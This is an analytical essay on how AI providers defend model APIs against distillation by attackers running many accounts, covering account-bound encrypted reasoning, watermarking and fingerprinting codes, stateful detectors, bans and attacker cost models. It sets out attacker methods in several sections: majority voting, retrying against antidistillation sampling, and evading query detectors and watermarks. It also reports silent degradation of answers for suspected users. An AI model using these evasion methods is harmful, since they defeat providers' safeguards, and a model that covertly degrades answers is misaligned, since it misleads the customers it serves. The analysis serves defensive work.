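A vote among three accounts takes fewer than three queries per picture on average, because the third account can't change the result if the first two agree. With 5% false labels, the average is about 2.1 queries (own calculation). An attacker may not need to vote at all if false labels are rare and random. Such labels can't be predicted from the pictures, so a copy trained on all the labels should still learn mostly correct answers. Voting fails only if most of the labels are false, as they are for an account that D-ADD has flagged.

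A provider could give the same wrong answer to the same input on every account, so that comparing answers across accounts would not reveal the error. But the change would then no longer differ by account, and honest customers would get the same errors as attackers. With text, an attacker might also get a new error by rewording the question.

### Asking again when the output is text

Attackers can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer, even though they can't average two essays. Libon and colleagues tested this against *antidistillation sampling*, a defence that makes a language model favour words estimated, using a stand-in for the attacker's model, to make a copy learn badly. The defence treats all accounts alike, but extra accounts still let an attacker make more queries.

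The prompts were 5,231 school maths problems, and the tests used settings at which the protected model still solved at least 70% of such problems. In the original evaluation of the defence, the attacker asked each question once and trained on the answers as received. In that setting, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the protected model's own accuracy by 20%.

Libon and colleagues recovered much of the performance the copy had lost by deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training, which takes no extra queries. They then let the attacker ask again, up to twice in a row, when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest of five settings, a copy trained using twice as many queries as prompts did almost as well as one trained on unprotected answers. In a further test, letting the attacker choose the first word of each answer added about 5 percentage points.

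At stronger settings, honest users also get more wrong answers and have to ask again. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the attacker as many tries as an honest user would need to get a correct answer, and the copy recovered nearly all of its accuracy. Strengthening the defence therefore also justifies giving the attacker more tries. The attack relies on knowing which answers are wrong, which is easy for maths problems with known solutions and much harder for legal advice or an essay.

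The same defence looked effective or nearly useless depending on what the attacker was allowed to do. Libon and colleagues want every claim about such a defence to state the attacker's query budget, data budget and how the attacker can access the model. For a defence that differs by account, the claim should also state the number of accounts, since a test with one account can't measure what an attacker learns by comparing the outputs of several.

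*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine settings of defences that change a language model's output, and most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that defences against distillation fail easily when the attacker goes on to train the copy by rewarding good answers.

### Reasoning that only one account can use

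Anthropic's API returns Claude's full reasoning as an encrypted *thinking block*, which the customer can't read but sends back with the next message so that Claude can build on the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) looked for the reasoning in the logs on a local computer and found a 600-character string instead of the text.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, blocks from Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or in one linked to it. Suppose that account A has a conversation with one of these models and somebody tries to continue it through account B:

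1. Account A receives Claude's visible answer and an encrypted block.
2. Account B sends the whole conversation, including the block, with a new message.
3. The API checks whether B created the block or is linked to the account that did.
4. If neither is true, the API drops the block and accepts the rest of the request. It returns no error and doesn't charge for the block.
5. Claude answers from the visible conversation, without its earlier reasoning.

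According to Anthropic's technical page for developers, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the reply lists any blocks the API dropped. The customer's stored conversation doesn't change, so account A can still continue it with the reasoning intact.

The rule makes it harder for distillers to continue collected transcripts from new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones. It also protects honest customers, because a stranger who finds a leaked transcript can't use the private information in its reasoning. A related rule covers more models, including Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. If the account that created a block is no longer in good standing, the API can leave that block out of another account's request.

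Account-bound reasoning avoids the main weakness of B4B's transformations, which have to leave representations useful to customers and therefore to thieves. Customers never calculate with a thinking block. They only send it back to Anthropic, which has the key, so the block can look like random characters to everybody else. If the encryption is sound, an attacker who sends the same prompt through two accounts learns nothing about how to convert one account's blocks into the other's.

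But the rule doesn't stop an account from trying to expose the reasoning in its own blocks. Anthropic says distillers commonly do this by altering earlier parts of a conversation, so a separate check rejects a block if anything before it has changed. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this check applies to every API account. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

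Neither rule protects the visible answers. An attacker can still pool finished code, explanations and summaries of reasoning from thousands of accounts, and they fit together as well as before. The rules therefore don't hinder an attacker who only wants examples of good answers.

### What honest developers pay

Most customers won't notice the account rule, because few move a conversation between accounts. Those who do may get a slower reply that uses more tokens, since Claude has to work without its earlier reasoning. This also happens to programmers who switch accounts during a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

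Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, or to the same organisation on Amazon's or Google's cloud. A company with separate accounts for testing and production can therefore share conversations between them. Failing to link two accounts does less harm here than with an encoder's per-account transformations, because a conversation can continue without its earlier reasoning.

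The check for altered conversations makes more work for developers. Some programs shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the model's tools partway through a task. These programs now get an error unless the developer changes them or lets the API drop the affected blocks. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits and warns against letting the API drop blocks for long, because this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces.

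Encrypting the block also has a drawback for every account. McCanna complained that a developer who needs a record of why an agent acted can't produce one from local files. The API supplies a summary, but it may leave out the step that mattered.

### Did extraction fall by 90 to 99%?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If this is right, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning.

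The estimate covers several defences together, including classifiers, bans, and limits on moving reasoning between models, conversations and accounts, so it doesn't show how much the account rule contributed. It also measures reasoning, so the number of visible answers that distillers collected may have fallen much less.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the "up to 100 times" figure is based on Anthropic's own estimates of what distillers extracted. Those estimates would miss reasoning taken by distillers Anthropic didn't notice. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new measures, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

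Even if the measures do keep the full reasoning out of reach, distillers can still train on the summaries. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on summaries solved 71.8% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4%. The difference is 43 problems, about three times what chance in the selection of problems would usually produce (own calculation).

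Hiding the reasoning makes the copy worse, but a copy trained on summaries still solves most of the problems. How much of the benefit is lost depends on how many problems the model could solve before this training. Summaries would give 58% of the improvement that full reasoning gives if the model started at 60% of the problems, but only 17% if it started at 70% (own calculation). A distiller might also make up for poorer examples by collecting more of them.

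### Worse answers for suspected accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. Most honest customers then keep getting normal answers, which is an advantage over defences like antidistillation sampling. But according to the agencies' advisory, the accused companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. The alterations therefore have to be small enough to pass these checks but large enough to degrade a model trained on the answers.

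An attacker with many accounts can check for altered answers more easily. If the provider suspects only some of the accounts, the attacker can compare their answers with the normal answers the others receive. A majority vote across the accounts then removes the altered answers, as it does random false labels, as long as the provider suspects fewer than half of the accounts. If the provider suspects all of them and alters their answers in the same way, comparing the accounts with each other reveals nothing. The attacker could still compare the answers with those of another company's model or, for code, run the program to see whether it works.

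Wrongly suspected customers are a more serious problem. A provider might have a million accounts, 1% of them belonging to distillers, and a detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would then alter the answers of 9,000 distillers and 9,900 honest customers. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of honest customers, 990 of them would still get altered answers (own calculation). The detector accuracy assumed here is optimistic when an account may have sent only a handful of prompts.

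A customer who receives a subtly altered answer may put faulty code into a product or act on bad medical information without learning that it was altered, whereas a customer whose request is refused knows something has gone wrong and can complain or use another model. Resellers make this worse because one reseller's account can carry requests from students and hobbyists as well as from distillers.

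Willison (2026) quotes an announcement in which Anthropic drew this distinction itself. In June, Anthropic introduced safeguards that quietly make Claude Fable 5 less effective for some work on competing models, unlike its measures against distillation, which users can see. It expected the new safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed Anthropic had not announced silent interventions of this kind before.

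Visible measures can also harm honest customers. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has resumed charging for certain requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including some blocked as distillation, in categories where Anthropic estimates a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a developer who sends a million permitted requests could pay for up to 1,000 that are blocked (own calculation), though the developer can see which ones they were.

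A provider could reduce the harm by returning less information instead of false information. Suspected accounts might get shorter summaries of the reasoning, or answers from a weaker model, with a notice that explains why. The provider would then give up on secretly spoiling a distiller's training data, and a distiller who saw the notice would know when to move to another account.

### Marks that show which account leaked a text

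A provider can also keep the quality of an answer the same and hide a watermark in it that identifies the account. A language model often has several good choices for the next word, and the watermark uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but someone with the key can detect it.

A provider could give every account its own key, but it would then have to try every key on any text it found. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) instead gives each user a binary number. The provider has two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks a user's text with the keys that match the digits of that user's number. For 180 million users, the numbers need 28 digits, so the provider tries 56 keys instead of 180 million (own calculation).

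A short watermarked excerpt shows only that the model wrote it, while a longer one also shows which user it was written for. Cohen and colleagues prove that their watermarks survive a limited amount of editing and remain detectable when a user refines the text over several prompts. Earlier proofs covered only a single prompt.

Marks of this kind could be useful against the trade in transcripts. Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations from data vendors, and marks in those conversations could have shown which accounts they came from. But marks would also make any text an honest customer publishes traceable to that customer's account, and some people would have good reasons to object to this.

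### What happens when several accounts mix their texts?

Cohen and colleagues use the example of a film to explain collusion. A distributor sends the film to several reviewers before its release, and each copy has a different code, with one digit hidden in each of several scenes. If a reviewer leaks the film, the distributor can tell from the code whose copy it was. But reviewers who work together can combine scenes from different copies.

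Simple numbers don't work as codes when reviewers collude. If the codes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the reviewers with 00 and 11 can combine the first scene from copy 00 with the second from copy 11. The leaked film then carries 01, and the distributor blames an innocent reviewer.

*Fingerprinting codes* are longer codes that still identify at least one colluder in such a mixture. Boneh and Shaw had shown that no such code can be both fixed in advance and free of errors, as *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) recounts. A provider therefore has to use secret random choices and accept a small chance of a false accusation. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found a much shorter code than theirs, which works as follows:

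1. For each position in the code, the provider draws a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each account gets a 1 at that position with probability p, and a 0 otherwise.
3. When a leaked copy turns up, the provider looks at the positions where it has a 1. An account that also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and an account that has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).
4. The provider accuses every account whose total exceeds a threshold.

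If p is 0.1, an account gains 3 points for a match and loses a third of a point for a mismatch. An innocent account matches 10% of the time, so its average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders score higher on average because they can only choose among the digits they received. When the leaked copy has a rare 1, at least one of them must have received it.

This also explains why the code has to be so long when there are many colluders. With m positions, an innocent account's score strays from zero by up to about √m. The combined score of c colluders grows in proportion to m, so their average score grows in proportion to m/c. For the guilty to stand out, m/c has to be several times larger than √m, which means that m has to grow with c². Tardos's code has a length of

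100 × c² × ln(1/ε),

where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent account.

Later work reduced the factor of 100. *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* (Blayer and Tassa) cut the length to about a quarter. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) brought the factor down to π², or about 10. The table compares this with the original for an error probability of one in a million (own calculation).

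| Colluding accounts | Tardos's code, in bits | Code by Skoric and colleagues, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138,000 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1.4 billion | 140 million |
| 20,000 | 550 billion | 55 billion |

A provider with a million innocent customers would need codes twice as long to keep the chance of accusing any of them at one in a million (own calculation). No code can avoid the growth with c², because Tardos proved that the length is the shortest possible up to a constant factor.

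Even if a provider could hide one bit in every word, Tardos's code for ten colluders would take 138,000 words, the length of a long novel. The largest number of colluders in the table corresponds to a proxy service that, according to Anthropic, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. At 1,000 words each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count would total 16 billion words, less than a third of what even the shorter code requires for that many colluders (own calculation). The marks that Cohen and colleagues designed need still more text, because the amount grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders.

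The film reviewers all receive the same film, but an attacker usually sends different prompts from different Sybil accounts, so each answer comes from only one account. If a long answer turns up unchanged, a 28-digit number may be enough to trace it, however many other accounts the attacker has. The long codes are needed when the attacker mixes short passages from many accounts and no single passage can hold the full number.

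An attacker can also have another model rewrite the answers, as Zhipu did when it cleaned up the reasoning it had collected. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proved strong limits on how well watermarks can withstand a determined attacker with enough resources. They argue that watermarks are still worthwhile because even a little extra work can deter some people.

Often the provider never sees the collected answers, only a model trained on them. The guarantees by Cohen and colleagues cover text that somebody has copied and edited, but a trained model writes new text. If every answer carried the same watermark, the model's writing might show a trace of it, because all the training examples would push the model the same way. Different marks for 20,000 accounts would push it in different directions and largely cancel out, like random errors.

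Cohen and colleagues note that even when tracing succeeds, a provider can't in general expect to identify more than one colluding account, because the group can always leak a single member's copy. A film distributor may be able to find the other colluders from one name, but a provider that bans one of 20,000 sybil accounts achieves almost nothing unless that account leads it to the rest.

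## Can a provider link sybil accounts or make them expensive?

A provider can reduce the advantage of having many accounts, but it can't rule out sybil accounts. It can look for accounts with the same operator and apply one limit to the whole group, or it can make each account cost more. Both measures also affect honest customers, and a wealthy attacker may pay the extra cost.

### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

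In 2002, Douceur considered a network of computers that have no prior knowledge of one another and no central authority to verify identities. A member of such a network can either test a newcomer itself or rely on other members to vouch for the newcomer.

A test has to demand something that two computers can do together but one can't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time or storing twice as much random data. This causes two problems:

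1. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can pass as ρ members.
2. Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass it under one name, then use the same computer to pass it again under another, as often as they like.

Vouching doesn't solve these problems. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer for whom q members vouch. An attacker who gets q identities through tests can use them to vouch for any number of invented members. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can pass the tests of q members under one name and those of q others under the next. In a network with 1,000 honest members and q = 10, this gives the attacker 100 identities (own calculation).

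The second problem rules out puzzles at sign-up for a model API, because customers arrive at different times. If a puzzle took an ordinary laptop one minute, a single laptop could open 1,440 accounts a day, or about 20,000 in two weeks (own calculation). Douceur points out that storage is different, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and the same disk space can't serve two identities. If each account had to store 100 gigabytes, 20,000 accounts would need 2 petabytes (own calculation), but every honest customer would also have to set aside 100 gigabytes.

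A model API has a central authority, the company that opens the accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. But the authority must ensure that nobody gets two identities, and Douceur doesn't explain how. According to the survey, this takes manual or in-person checks, which can be costly and slow, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

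A provider can avoid this work by relying on other organisations. A payment card shows that a bank accepted the customer, and a phone number shows that a phone company did, but neither organisation promises that each person has only one card or number. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so depended on whoever assigns them. This protection was weakened when designers unconnected with the network introduced a privacy feature that let computers change their addresses.

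### Finding accounts with the same operator

Without proof of identity, a provider can still look for signs that accounts belong together. In its February report, Anthropic mentioned shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata and related IP addresses. It also compared prompts across accounts. One prompt, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, could have come from any office worker, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

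A single shared sign is usually weak evidence that two accounts have the same operator, because so many pairs of accounts could share it by chance. Suppose that one operator runs 20,000 of a provider's million accounts. Only about 1 in 2,500 pairs of accounts then belongs to that operator. If a sign is 1,000 times as common in these pairs as in others, a pair that shows it has only a 29% chance of belonging to the operator. With two independent signs of this strength, the chance rises to 99.8% (own calculation).

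In practice, the signs are rarely independent. Colleagues in one office may share a network, a company card and a set of prompt templates, so three matches between their accounts are weaker evidence of a single owner than three independent matches would be. The provider also has to be careful when joining linked pairs into larger groups. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a university network with C, treating all three as one customer could eventually merge the whole university with an attacker.

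Operators can disguise some signs that accounts are linked more easily than others. They can easily vary timing and wording, but separate payment methods cost money or involve fraud. Trying to link accounts therefore makes them more expensive to operate, even when it fails to identify them.

### One limit for the whole group

Once a provider has linked accounts, it can base a limit or penalty on their combined activity. B4B could do this easily by marking a bucket as filled if any account in the group has filled it. Three accounts that each cover a different 27% of the buckets would then count as one account with 80% coverage. The σ of their noise would rise from 0.0001 to 1, so the attacker would gain nothing by splitting queries among them.

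Linking accounts helps even when the provider doesn't find the whole group. If an attacker needs 20 accounts to get around a quota, and the provider links accounts in groups of five, with each group sharing one quota, the attacker needs 100 accounts instead (own calculation).

A mistaken link can do serious harm under B4B, though. If the provider wrongly merged a shoe shop with the three accounts, the shop would also get noise with a σ of 1, which would spoil its representations without warning. A shared quota would do less harm, because the shop would get an error message and could complain.

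OpenAI goes further and bans whole networks of accounts together. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report, OpenAI has banned thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week, and bans rose markedly in the summer. The report warns that one exposed account can get all the accounts linked to it banned. This makes large networks riskier to run, but it also does more harm when accounts are linked by mistake.

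### Comparing queries from all accounts

A provider can also compare each query with earlier queries from all accounts, without working out who runs which account. Researchers developed such *stateful* defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Finding the right changes often takes many queries with nearly identical pictures. If the detector stores queries from all accounts together, it can compare these pictures no matter how many accounts send them.

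Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested three recent detectors whose designers had reported that a leading attack never succeeded against them. One, AdvQDet, turns each picture into a representation and compares it with those of earlier pictures. If two are too similar, it treats the new query as an attack and returns the earlier picture's answer. Its designers reported that it detected attacks after three queries.

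Ali and colleagues made successive queries look different by changing the border around the part of the picture they were working on. Against the detector AdvQDet, this attack succeeded on 39% of pictures with the smallest changes they allowed and on 75.5% with the largest, after up to 22 fresh starts. The other two detectors, GWAD and QPA, were also vulnerable. Cropping each picture at random before classifying it cut success rates by up to 26.5%.

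Memory is another weakness. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users, and QPA clears its records every 24 hours. Ali and colleagues point out that an attacker with several accounts can stop when detected, wait for the shared records to expire and start again.

These detectors would do little against ordinary model stealing, because a thief can send a different picture every time. They would be more useful against an attacker who tries to undo per-account transformations by sending the same queries from several accounts. Two unrelated customers are unlikely to send the same 2,500 pictures, so repeated pictures would link the accounts, and comparing representations would also catch slightly cropped versions. The main exception is standard research collections such as ImageNet, which many honest customers use. An attacker could avoid repeating pictures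 by training a copy of the model with a separate output layer for each account.

### Bans and how long accounts last

The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that by October 12, 2026, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. For comparison, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day (own calculation).

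The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because an attacker can replace the accounts. Just Security, a US law and policy site, writes that new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned, and did so within hours. A better measure is how much an account collects before it is banned. In two hours, an account at Alibaba's peak rate would collect only about 70 exchanges, but one that sent 60 requests a minute would collect 7,200. To keep an account below 2,049 replies in two hours, the provider would have to limit it to 17 requests a minute (own calculation).

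Anthropic also has a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. The classifier's reported false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons. That figure is for the classifier alone and doesn't measure what share of banned accounts were innocent.

Distillers are also paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing their traffic. A provider that needs the money, or doubts that its rivals will also refuse distillers, has a reason to tolerate them.

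### Identity checks and limits on new accounts

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. Anthropic has strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says attackers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Checking only these routes affects fewer people than checking everyone, but attackers can switch to others.

Even a perfect document check doesn't show who will use an account. A person can pass the check and then sell or lend the account, and a stolen account comes with its owner's good record. The check mainly raises the price of an account and gives the provider a name to ban, so that the same person can't sign up again the next day.

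The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually high usage for their price. They say the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A flat subscription doesn't charge per query, so a distiller gets the most for its money by using each subscription to the limit, but this also makes the account easier to notice.

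Lower limits for new accounts also slow an attacker down, if the provider raises them only once it trusts an account. Age alone would be a poor test of trust, because an attacker can leave an account unused until it is old enough. Months of ordinary paid use would be a better test. But a legitimate start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular would also hit these limits.

### Sharing warnings between companies

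A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look small to each of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model makers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare activity with one another. 许 adds that without such cooperation, distillers can switch to a model with weaker protection.

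Sharing also spreads mistakes. If four companies each wrongly banned 0.1% of honest customers, independently of one another, almost nobody would lose access to all four, but about 0.4% would if every company copied the others' bans (own calculation). A company could avoid copying most of these mistakes by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate an account rather than to ban it.

### What does the attack cost?

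The attacker's bill is

total cost = K × a + N × p,

where K is the number of accounts, a the price of each, N the number of queries and p the price per query. The price a includes everything needed to get one working account, such as fees and the work of passing checks.

Unlike B4B's noise, a fixed price per account makes splitting more expensive, because K accounts cost K times as much as one. How much this matters depends on n, the number of replies an account collects before the provider bans it. If the outputs are the same for every account, K is N/n, rounded up.

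With per-account transformations, each account after the first uses up m replies before it adds anything useful. To get the equivalent of U replies from a single account, the attacker needs

K = (U − m) / (n − m)

accounts, again rounded up, provided that n is greater than m.

In this example, an attacker wants 100,000 useful replies from an encoder. Each account costs $10 and sends 1,000 queries a day at $0.001 per query, and m is 2,049. The prices are invented (own calculation).

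| Account lifetime | Replies per account | Accounts, same outputs for all | Total cost | Accounts, with transformations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10,000 | 10 | $200 | 13 | $255 |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 34 | $440 | 103 | $1,339 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 100 | $1,100 | not possible | – |
| 2 hours | 83 | 1,205 | $12,150 | not possible | – |

Fast bans and transformations are much stronger together than either is alone. The effect is greatest when accounts last only a little longer than the minimum. Cutting their lifetime from 3 days to 2.5 raises the number of accounts needed from 103 to 218 with transformations, but only from 34 to 40 without them (own calculation).

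The "not possible" entries depend on the encoder using all 2,048 directions and on well-chosen keys. If the representations varied in only 100 directions, m would be 101, and an attacker whose accounts lasted one day would need 112 of them, costing about $1,230 in total (own calculation), barely more than without transformations.

Raising the price of an account to $100 would increase the cost without transformations from $200 to $1,100 if accounts last ten days, and from $12,150 to $120,600 if they last two hours (own calculation). A hobbyist copying a model would probably give up at the higher figure, but a company expecting to save millions in training costs might not. At $100 each, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February count would have cost $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange (own calculation).

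The resale market suggests that accounts are currently cheap. If the sellers whom Dekker followed really delivered Claude at 6% of the official price and still made a profit, each account must have cost them less than 6% of the official price of the usage it provided. A provider would have to make accounts much more expensive to change that.

A higher account price also affects small customers most. At the prices in the example, a shop that sends 3,000 product photos pays $3 for its queries, so a $100 account would raise its bill to $103. A refundable deposit would be fairer, because the shop would get the money back after a period of normal use and a banned attacker would not. If the provider wrongly banned 0.1% of honest customers, honest customers would lose an average of 10 cents each (own calculation), although the few who were banned would lose the full $100 and their access.

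### What honest customers risk

To link accounts, a provider has to keep and compare payment details, network addresses, request timing and prompts, and this information can reveal a lot about people. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and it could in the same way identify an honest customer who wanted to stay anonymous. A query memory shared across accounts can also leak information between customers. If a detector like AdvQDet answers a new picture with the stored answer to a similar one, a customer may be able to tell that somebody else has sent such a picture.

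Separate customers can look linked because of how they connect. Students on a university network may share an internet address, and an aggregator's customers may all reach the provider through one account. A limit on each linked group would make these customers compete for a single allowance. The provider could ask an aggregator to attach a separate pseudonym to each user's requests, but it would then have to trust the aggregator not to invent users.

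The effect of a 0.1% false-alarm rate on honest customers depends on how often the provider runs the test. If a detector with this error rate examined every account once a day, and its errors were independent, it would flag 31% of honest customers at least once a year. Acting only after three alarms would reduce this to about 0.6% (own calculation), but the provider would miss accounts that the attacker uses only briefly. The errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers, such as a picture agency with very varied queries. Fewer customers would then be affected, but waiting for three alarms would do little to protect them.

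Identity checks exclude people who have no accepted document or live in a country the provider doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a student there can't get an account by proving who they are. The student can still use a reseller, and their requests make distillers using the same reseller harder to find.
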